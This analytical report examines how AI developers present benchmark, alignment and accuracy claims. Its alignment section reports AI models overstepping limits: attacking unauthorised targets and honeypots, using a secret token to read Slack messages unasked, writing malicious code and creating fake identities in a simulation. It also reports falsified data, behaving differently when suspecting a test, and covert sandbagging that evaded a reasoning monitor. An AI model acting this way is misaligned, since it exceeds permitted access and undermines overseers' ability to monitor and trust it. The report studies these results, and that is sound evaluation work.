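Readers can't calculate the second number from the first. If Sol had a 55.9% chance on every task and its attempts were independent, it would have solved 1 − 0.441⁴, or about 96%, within four attempts. It solved far fewer, presumably because most of its failures were on tasks it could hardly ever do. OpenAI was therefore right to publish both numbers for both models. A pass@4 score is useful when the user can recognise a success, for example because the program runs, but it overstates a model's usefulness when the user would have to guess which of four answers is correct.

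A dispute much like the one over Grok 3 arose in September 2026, this time over scaffolds. OpenAI's launch table compared Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, with Sol's 7.8%, but Astra had used OpenAI's own scaffold and Sol had used the benchmark's standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage had repeated the unfair one.

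OpenAI had a serious argument for its scaffold. The standard one discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex use both settings, so scores from the standard scaffold may understate the performance their users get.

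But this argument applies to Sol as much as to Astra. OpenAI had known for five weeks that the two settings roughly tripled Sol's score on the public games, yet it compared Astra's score with the settings to Sol's score without them. A footnote disclosed the scaffold used for Astra but did not mention that Sol's was different. Astra's improvement on the standard scaffold, from 7.8% to 62.7%, was impressive enough to announce by itself.

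### Why the best of many variants scores too high

Near the end of development, a company often has several candidate versions of a model. If it tests them all and publishes only the best score, that score will tend to be too high, even if every test was fair.

Suppose 27 variants each have a true score of 1,300. A test with a limited number of questions or votes adds a random error to each score, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average measured score is still about 1,300, but the company publishes the highest, which is the one with the largest upward error.

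If the errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve, the expected best score is

μ + σ × m(N),

where μ is the true score, σ is the standard deviation of the error, and m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. For 27 variants m is about 2.0, so the best score is expected to be about 1,320, which is 20 points too high.

| Variants tested | Expected excess in the best score, if σ = 10 |
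|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

The first few extra variants add most of the excess. Reducing the error helps more than limiting the number of variants. Quadrupling the votes per variant halves σ and therefore the excess.

A fresh measurement of the winner removes the bias. The company chose that variant partly because of its luck in the first test, but that luck doesn't carry over to a new test, so the new score is expected to be 1,300. If a leaderboard pools the old votes with the new ones, the bias shrinks gradually, to 10 points when there are as many new votes as old ones and to 2 points when there are nine times as many.

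Real variants usually differ in quality, and when they do, some of the winner's lead is genuine. Let τ be the standard deviation of the variants' true scores. The winner's expected lead over the average variant is m(N) × √(σ² + τ²). The genuine share of that lead, τ² / (σ² + τ²), is the part expected to remain on a fresh test. If both standard deviations are 10, the best of 27 variants leads by about 28 points, half of them genuine. If τ is 20 and σ stays at 10, the lead is about 45 points, of which 36 are genuine.

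The genuine part of a score gain is an improvement at whatever the test rewards, which may not be what customers want. Customers benefit from it only if the company sells them the variant that scored highest.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena and now as Arena, is a public leaderboard that became popular with developers. xAI cited an Arena score of 1402 when it launched Grok 3. Visitors type a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena then uses a statistical model called Bradley–Terry to turn the votes into a score for each AI model. The difference between two models' scores predicts how often one beats the other. A model with a 20-point lead is predicted to win about 53% of votes.

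In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these votes, or "battles", and 243 models from 42 providers, between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies tested many variants privately and could choose which one to release. They identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google that were tested between January and March 2025, but none from academic labs. Meta's total was 43 when variants on Arena's separate leaderboard for images were included.

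As an experiment, they also submitted the same checkpoint of Aya-Vision-8B, a small open-weight model from the Canadian company Cohere, twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models ranked between them. Two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

The first gap is roughly the size chance would produce. The margins of error were around 20 points either way. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the standard deviation is roughly 10, and two identical models would typically differ by about 11 points. Arena's *Our response* makes the same point and concludes that the experiment shows nothing wrong. However, the experiment does show that a difference of four places in the ranking can be due to chance alone, which matters if a company can publish the luckier result.

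The main technical dispute is over how much a company gains by this. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain but describe it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that the size of the gain came entirely from a spread of scores the researchers had picked arbitrarily. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note in Arena's defence, adds that the simulation mixes real differences between variants with measurement error, and that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

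Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each. By the formula above, that implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, and a gain of about 10 points for 27 equally good variants. The margins in the Aya experiment imply about 20. Both numbers are much smaller than 100, so Arena was right about the simulation. But even 10 points can move a model up a place or two near the top, where rank matters most to a company's marketing department.

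Arena also said that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. This is correct, but most press coverage comes in the first days after a launch, before many new votes have come in. Arena promised to mark scores as "provisional" until a model had collected 2,000 fresh votes, if its developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. This would be a good remedy for scores inflated by luck, but it wouldn't reveal how the other variants did.

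Arena first replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison thought this reply overlooked that companies could still submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best. He said this rewards tuning for the leaderboard and hides useful information about how well the developers are doing. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score permanently and limiting each provider to, for example, three variants at a time.

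Several other disagreements are smaller than they look. Arena complained that the researchers had put open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard when the true figure was 40.9%. The paper gives 8.9% for models with fully open licences and 29.7% for those with open weights only, a total of 38.6%. Arena also said that its access policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed. This is compatible with the finding that academic labs tested none, if few of them knew of the policy or had variants to spare.

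Private testing also gives companies data. A provider that serves its own model receives the prompts visitors type, and Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture with 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show the same gain on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues found little benefit on other tasks, which suggests the training taught the model a style of answer more than general ability.

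Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. They disclosed this, and said they began the study after noticing that Arena showed their own open-weight model to visitors less often than closed ones. Their competing interest is a reason to check the more dramatic estimates, such as the 100 points, but it matters less for the count of Meta's variants, which Arena did not dispute in its reply.

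### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta tested those 27 variants while it was preparing to launch Llama 4. It released the models in April 2025. In an announcement that Willison quotes, Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, praised the cost and performance of one of them, Llama 4 Maverick, and cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put the experimental version second on the leaderboard.

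The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta released for download was different from the one that scored highly on the Arena leaderboard. The leaderboard listed the high-scoring model as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and Meta described it elsewhere as "optimized for conversationality". Testers soon noticed the discrepancy. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena did not specifically forbid customised models, and that Meta had correctly labelled this one as experimental. But the label did not make clear that the model with that score was unavailable to the public.

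Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The Decoder (2025) reports that the model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emojis. When Arena applied "style control", a statistical adjustment for length and formatting, the experimental version dropped from second to fifth. In a statement that Willison reproduces, Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences, and that Arena had changed its own policies. Arena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on April 12.

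Luck in choosing among 27 variants can't explain a fall that large. In the Aya experiment, a 17-point gap spanned four places and a 38-point gap spanned nine. Meta's experimental version was evidently better at winning votes, so the variants really differed. A fresh test of the same variant would have confirmed most of its lead, but customers needed a test of the model they could download. Arena also says it publishes scores only for publicly available models, yet the experimental version had a public rank.

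The rank of 32nd isn't a fair summary of the released model either. Score differences in that part of the table were small, and the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On Artificial Analysis's index, Maverick scored 49, close to GPT-4o's 50. The firm later raised Maverick's score to 50 after deciding to accept answers in the form "The best answer is A". This grading change alone raised the smaller Scout model's score from 36 to 43.

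Meta's explanations varied. A spokesperson told The Verge that the company experimented with all kinds of custom variants. Al-Dahle denied that Meta had trained on benchmark questions and blamed uneven quality on services that were still adjusting their software. A few weeks later, in a podcast interview that Willison quotes, Mark Zuckerberg said it was "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick to get near the top of the rankings. He said the released version had no such tuning and that Meta cared more about its products than about benchmarks that companies could easily game. The tuning explains why the released model ranked lower, but not why Meta put the tuned version's score in the launch announcement.

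In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. If so, the launch chart combined scores from different models, and no single version had all the strengths it showed.

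LeCun said he had had almost no involvement in Meta's language models since the first Llama, and he was starting a company on the premise that such models are a dead end. His statement is therefore better evidence of what people at Meta believed than of who chose which variant. The Arena score confirms his statement for one benchmark, but there is no comparable public evidence for the others.

### Test questions in the training data

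A benchmark score can also be too high because the model saw the questions during training. Many benchmarks and their solutions are online, so this train-test overlap can be unintentional. Al-Dahle's denial concerned deliberate training on test questions, so it would be true even if Llama 4's training data had accidentally included copies of some questions.

Readers can't correct a score for overlap between the benchmark and the training data because they would need to know both how many questions the model saw and how much that helped. Suppose a model scores 80%. If it had seen a fifth of the questions and got all of those right, it scored 75% on the rest. If it had seen half and got all of those right, it scored only 60% on the rest. If seeing the questions didn't help, 80% is accurate. Overlap can also distort rankings, because rival models have different training data and may have seen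 different questions.

A developer can search its training data for a benchmark's questions and report the model's score on those that don't appear there, but no company in the Transparency Index adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and the benchmark questions.

Overlap between a benchmark and training data can eventually make the benchmark useless. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes it as the most visible example of several faults, including leaked questions and wrong reference answers. The paper proposes that every leaderboard have an audit trail, with leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of questions. Readers could then see the size of the problem without the developer having to publish its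 training data.

Another solution is to use questions that are newer than the training data. xAI tested Grok 3 on AIME 2025 a week after the exam came out, which makes direct copying unlikely. OpenAI was concerned that Astra's training data might have covered the old software vulnerabilities in ExploitBench, so it built a new version from 20 serious vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. Astra's score fell from 100% to 39.0%, and Sol's from 78.5% to 5.5%.

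The drop in score doesn't measure overlap by itself, because the new vulnerabilities may be harder, and OpenAI says some may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. But the drop does show that a perfect score on the old set did not mean Astra could exploit nearly any vulnerability of this kind.

### What a 2026 launch page discloses

OpenAI's page for Astra has more than a dozen footnotes, many of them about test conditions. In them, OpenAI discloses, for instance, that Astra received extra instructions on one coding benchmark, that the company removed a six-hour time limit from a hacking test, and that some scores under the name Fable belong to Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI also warns that it tested its models in a research environment or through the API, so answers in ChatGPT may differ slightly.

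The most important note is "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." A customer can choose how long Astra reasons, and OpenAI reported whichever setting scored best on each benchmark, so different rows may reflect different settings. Choosing the best of several settings also has the same effect as choosing the best of several variants, although the effect is small when the tests are long and the settings score similarly.

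ARC-AGI-3 allows a check, because the benchmark's owner published every setting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results. The costs are for a full run, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, OpenAI's settings | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
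| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

OpenAI's 99.9% came from the "high" setting, while "max" scored 98.6%. Choosing the best setting added little, because all six scores with OpenAI's scaffold were within about three points of each other. The choice of scaffold mattered far more. Astra scored higher in OpenAI's scaffold with no extended reasoning than in the standard scaffold with the maximum, and at lower cost. ARC Prize now reports both scaffolds on its leaderboard and labels them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a score of 100% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, again only with OpenAI's settings.

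Footnotes are less useful if the numbers above them keep changing. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's page and found that five metrics had changed after publication. Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%, and is now back at 87.8%. OpenAI also reversed its change to Sol's score on the new ExploitBench. It has since added a note that the restored 5.5% reflects the benchmark's 300-turn limit, which customers using Sol at its maximum setting wouldn't face. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, an evaluation company, said that late changes are common before a launch and suggested that companies state what they changed. The note on Sol's score does this, and it would have prevented some of the suspicion if OpenAI had published it with the first revision.

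OpenAI's table lists 67.0 for Astra on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index but leaves Fable 5.1's cell blank. According to TNW, Fable 5.1 leads that index with 70. The score may not have been available when OpenAI made the table, but without it, readers can't tell from the table that Fable 5.1 is ahead.

Astra and Sol both scored about 61 on Artificial Analysis's broader Intelligence Index. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that another independent tester, Vals AI, found no major advance either. But Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard scaffold, and some commentators concluded that the index had failed to measure Astra's real progress. Artificial Analysis replaced the index the day after publishing its Astra results. The new version has harder tasks and more private questions.

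## Claims about safety and accuracy, and the tests behind them

OpenAI also calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and "our most aligned model" on its launch page. A model is aligned, roughly, if it does what its developers and users intend and stays within the limits they set. No benchmark measures alignment directly, and it has no standard unit, so readers who want to check the claim have to find the tests behind it.

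"The world's most aligned" is a broader claim than "our most aligned" because it compares Astra with every other company's models as well as OpenAI's earlier ones. There is very little evidence for the broader claim. Only one of the six rows in the alignment table on OpenAI's launch page has results for other companies' models. That row covers an internal test of computer use, in which Astra caused unintended outcomes in 2.4% of cases and three Claude models did so in 9.5% to 18.3%. The cell for Google's model is empty, and the table has no column for Meta or xAI.

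### The tests behind "most aligned"

The result in the launch page's introduction comes from a test that OpenAI calls the ExploitGym honeypot. ExploitGym is a public hacking benchmark in which a model has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden "flag". For some of the hardest tasks, OpenAI planted a second flag in the surrounding infrastructure, which the model had no permission to attack. OpenAI devised the test after its own agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 while working on difficult ExploitGym problems.

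OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results of this test and several others. The first three rows below show results at maximum reasoning effort.

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Attacking the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Blocked action | Retrying or evading after a second model has refused permission | 5% | 0% |
| Warnings | Looking for a way round an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
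| Office tasks, basic set-up | Unintended outcomes, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Office tasks, users' default set-up | The same | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Simulated coding work at OpenAI | Serious misbehaviour, according to a monitoring program | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra did better than Sol on every row, but some of the differences are smaller than the one OpenAI put first. Astra still tried to get round a restriction in about a fifth of the "warnings" runs, a result the launch page omits. On the office tasks, Sol failed more than five times as often as Astra in the basic set-up but less than three times as often in the default set-up, which includes a policy on when to ask for the user's approval. The launch page also lists Sol's honeypot rate as 48.2% instead of 55.4%, perhaps because it shows each model's best result at any reasoning effort.

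The test in the last row comes closest to ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and had Sol and Astra each redo the final step, while another model imitated the software tools' responses. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and if the flags are independent, the true reduction is probably between 30% and 70%. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

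A model may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. In the simulated coding work, Astra's reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is reassuring, but the check covers only suspicions that the models wrote down.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, was more cautious about its own results. In one of its tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in 50.6% of samples that it might be in a test. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

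Flags could also have fallen partly because the monitoring program missed more misbehaviour. OpenAI says it identified misbehaviour in the coding work by judging the model's written reasoning, and it found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's.

A separate test shows how large that problem could be. OpenAI told both models to deliberately do badly on an exam about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. If Astra tried this covertly, OpenAI wrote, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Transformer, a publication on AI policy, quotes OpenAI researcher Marcus Williams as being "very worried" that Astra is already underperforming on safety tasks it doesn't like. This is one employee's suspicion, and the test shows only that Astra can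 underperform covertly when told to.

AISI found more misbehaviour than OpenAI had found in its honeypot test. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. For example, it wrote malicious code for an open-source project and created fake identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its behaviour. OpenAI included these results in the system card but not on the launch page.

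OpenAI gives no pass mark for its alignment tests. It says Astra had to pass "blocking" alignment evaluations before most staff could use it as a coding agent, so it presumably has some internal standard. It also says it won't accept further losses in its ability to monitor models "beyond a limit", but doesn't specify the limit. Readers can see that Astra did better than Sol, but they can't tell how poor a result would have led OpenAI to delay the launch.

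Outsiders could repeat little of this work. A skilled team could plant its own honeypot in ExploitGym, but OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that apply to customers. The coding tasks are private. API users receive summaries of Astra's reasoning, and AISI found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing in long simulated hacking tasks.

The tests are good evidence that Astra breaks rules less often than Sol in the situations OpenAI chose. Calling Astra "the world's most aligned model" is mostly advertising. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of failures in its tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

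### What readers need to know about a safety test

OpenAI reports its biology tests more fully than its alignment tests, partly because specialists have worked out what a report on biology tests should contain. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard's 28 criteria cover subjects such as the threat a test is meant to measure and any disagreement over the results. They assess only the report, so a developer could score well by describing a weak test thoroughly.

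Readers mainly need six facts. Here is what OpenAI disclosed about one of Astra's tests, a set of virology questions from the non-profit SecureBio:

| What readers need | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|
| The task | 322 questions about problems in laboratory experiments; an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false one |
| The version tested | Astra with its trained refusals, so OpenAI adds a second score that counts refusals as correct |
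| The effort spent drawing out the model's ability | "A variety of elicitation methods", with few details |
| A human baseline | 36 virology experts, who averaged 22.1% |
| The threshold | 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile |
| The uncertainty | 55.8% as scored, or 63.1% with refusals counted as correct |

Both scores are so far above the threshold that the missing details hardly matter, but in other cases such details matter a great deal. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe how the format of an earlier version of this test hid an improvement. OpenAI had given o3 an easier form, in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio later tested both models in the harder form, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had disclosed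 the format, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method, but a reader of the o3 report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

A missing human baseline can be just as misleading. Google's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see steady progress but not how the model compared with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. The virology comparison favors Gemini, because the experts had taken a harder form of the test.

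Reed and colleagues scored three reports from spring 2025, chosen because they were among the most detailed available. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19.

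The three developers' reports fell short on different criteria. A report that matched the best of the three on every criterion would have at least partly met 16 of the 23, but only eight in full. None of the three met any of the other seven, even partly. They didn't give sample questions, fully explain how the testers had drawn out the model's ability, or state which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

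All three scorers had helped write the standard, and they acknowledge that others might judge some criteria differently. They let the companies' safety teams comment before finalizing the scores. The reports came out before the standard existed, so the scores describe common practice rather than a failure to follow agreed rules.

Astra's card is better than the o3 report in some of these respects. It uses the harder virology format, and it states the number of questions, the experts' results and a threshold for each of four tests of laboratory knowledge. Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, so OpenAI treats it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, meaning it might give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

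One of the three results depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. On a 60-question test of hands-on knowledge, Astra answered 63.3% correctly, below the 80% threshold. Counting its refusals as correct raised the score to 90%. This is a sensible precaution, because a model may refuse questions it could answer, but the 90% is only an upper bound on what Astra would have scored if it had answered every question.

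In the fourth test, on errors in published laboratory procedures, Astra scored 45.4% with refusals counted as correct, below the threshold of 54%. If the 108 questions are a random sample of such problems, the margin of error is about nine points either way, just enough to reach the threshold.

OpenAI also ran four tests for its higher "Critical" level, which concerns help to experts in creating new threats, and Astra scored below the threshold on all four. These thresholds are much less firm than those for the lower level. OpenAI calls them preliminary, expects to change them, and based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The finding that Astra is below the Critical level therefore depends partly on those experts' guesses about where the level should be.

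### Secrecy about dangerous test material

Developers have a good reason to withhold some details of these tests, since a question about a dangerous pathogen could help someone who wants to cause harm. McCaslin and colleagues quote Anthropic's promise to publish key information about its evaluations, "not including sensitive details". Published questions can also end up in a model's training data, a problem known as train-test overlap. OpenAI presents the fact that its 60 test questions are unpublished as an advantage.

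In their standard, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer leave sensitive details out of its report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. A developer can also print one sample question with the pathogen's name removed, which reveals little of a private test. OpenAI did much the same in a 2024 study of biological threats.

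Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may also withhold the methods they used to draw out a model's ability because these could help attackers or are commercially valuable. An independent check would work here too. But these reasons don't explain all the gaps. For instance, Google left out the experts' virology scores, although OpenAI and Anthropic both published them.

### 98% accuracy, on a different kind of text

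Companies also advertise accuracy figures for their AI products, and two US authorities have acted against figures they thought went beyond the evidence. In the first case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the Arizona company Workado of deceptive advertising. Workado had advertised that its detection tool could tell human from AI writing with 98% accuracy, or 98.3% in some places.

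According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway made the model for an undergraduate thesis and released it for free. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published its results on several kinds of text. Workado advertised the result for academic text but sold the tool mainly for checking marketing copy and other everyday writing. It also claimed that the tool was trained on blog posts and Wikipedia, which the FTC says was false.

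The figure that most people remember from the case is 53%. In its first press release, the FTC called this the tool's "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content, but the complaint is more precise:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 98.3% | The accuracy Workado advertised, based on results for academic text |
| 74.5% | The students' best result for overall accuracy on a mix of human and AI text that was not academic |
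| 53.2% | The share of AI-written, non-academic text that the model correctly identified as AI-written |

The difference between the last two figures matters because a detector can either miss AI text or mislabel human text as AI. If both figures come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model correctly identified about 96% of the human texts, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. The FTC's remark that the tool did "barely better than a coin toss" is fair for its ability to catch AI text, which is the use the complaint was discussing, but not for its overall accuracy. That overall accuracy, 74.5%, is still far below 98%.

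Workado settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 21, 2025, the company may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence for them when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, including any records of how it avoided overlap between training and test data and why the test data suit the product's expected use. It also had to email its subscribers about the settlement and must send compliance reports to the FTC. The order lasts 20 years and doesn't require any payment.

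The FTC's final order doesn't require Workado to publish its evidence, or even a summary of it. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) had described a duty to post a summary online within a day of making a claim, and one of the final order's definitions still refers to a provision on a "Public Statement". Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, and one of them also wanted Workado to disclose its tools' performance on its website. The FTC declined, saying the order already requires evidence for any claim. Customers therefore have to rely on the FTC to check that evidence.

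### A hallucination rate for hospital software

In the second case, from September 2024, the disputed number was far smaller and the evidence was harder to judge. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the software.

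Pieces advertised that its software produced "critical" hallucinations less than 0.001% of the time and "severe" ones less than once in 100,000, which is the same rate. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, called the company's figures "likely inaccurate", according to Healthcare Dive. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its rate.

If the rate is per summary, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that it is below one in 100,000. The company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, so a check of that size was possible. But the rate means little unless readers know whether it counts errors per summary or per statement, what makes an error "severe", and who looked for errors. A reviewer who reads only the summary, and not the patient's record, would miss a plausible but invented diagnosis.

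Under the settlement, Pieces must for five years define any such metric in its advertising and disclose how it calculated it, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. The settlement also bans false or unsubstantiated claims about the company's products. It imposed no financial penalty, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Texas AG’s Landmark AI Settlement*.

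Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the attorney general's press release had misrepresented the agreement, and that the company "has accurately set forth its hallucination rate". Unlike the FTC's complaint against Workado, the case produced no well-known test result to compare with the advertised figure, so it is weaker evidence that the figure was wrong. But the agreement's remedy is more useful to customers, because hospitals can assess a rate if they know its definition and method, whereas Workado's customers have to trust that the evidence exists.

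### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Independent testers can play a similar role for safety claims to the auditor in the Texas settlement, if they have enough access and time. Apollo had three days to test Astra before launch, and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. AISI couldn't complete its tests of how well monitors catch Astra when it works as an agent. SecureBio had versions of Astra without some of the usual refusals, and it measured a score of 57.8% on the virology test. OpenAI's figures imply about 60% by the same method, which leaves out refused questions, so SecureBio roughly confirmed OpenAI's result on that test.

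Two developers have since offered more lasting access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. The company compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

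In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire to serve as "embedded" assessors. Each publishes its findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay could do more harm than a redaction, because customers may already depend on a model by the time they learn of a problem.

Each of the four also works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. If the scope doesn't include a subject, an assessor's report can leave it out without any redactions. If the scope allowed it, an assessor could investigate how much of Astra's misbehaviour the monitoring program missed in the simulated coding work, which outsiders can't find out through the API.

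## Changes to a model after release

Assessors who stay at a company can keep testing a model after release, but customers mostly rely on the card published at launch, and the product may have changed since. Mamirov and colleagues write that developers rarely update a model's documents after giving it new capabilities, further training or new safeguards, and that version records are often improvised or missing. They don't count how often this happens, so the claim is an informed impression.

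According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after it launched in ChatGPT. Each update involved new post-training, but the model was still called GPT-4o. OpenAI said it described its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches".

### What can change under one name

**Checkpoints.** Some API names, such as OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest, point to whichever version of a model the company currently chooses. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had another AI model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and graded the replies for behaviour such as flattery and pushing back. When they tested gpt-5-chat-latest again two months later, the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. Their main experiment used only 14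 opening prompts, so the size of the change is uncertain. But a study that identifies its model only by such a name can't be repeated if the model behind it has changed.

A company can edit a model's system prompt, the standing instructions the model is given, in minutes without retraining anything. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of xAI's Grok on the social network X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

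OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that automated monitors sent suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect very little traffic. According to a post in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI planned to notify users of the switch but was not yet doing so. API customers whose access OpenAI suspended for the same reason got an error message, which is less convenient than rerouting but tells them what happened.

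Anthropic notified users when Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5, but its average fallback rate of under 5% of sessions is of little use to people whose work often triggers the safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%, so a score published for Fable 5 would have measured the older model, Opus 4.8.

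**Quantization.** Users can't see whether a provider has quantized a model to save money. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models. Only two had disclosed any optimisation that could alter the answers. Together.ai mentioned quantization, and Fireworks AI mentioned reusing stored answers for similar requests.

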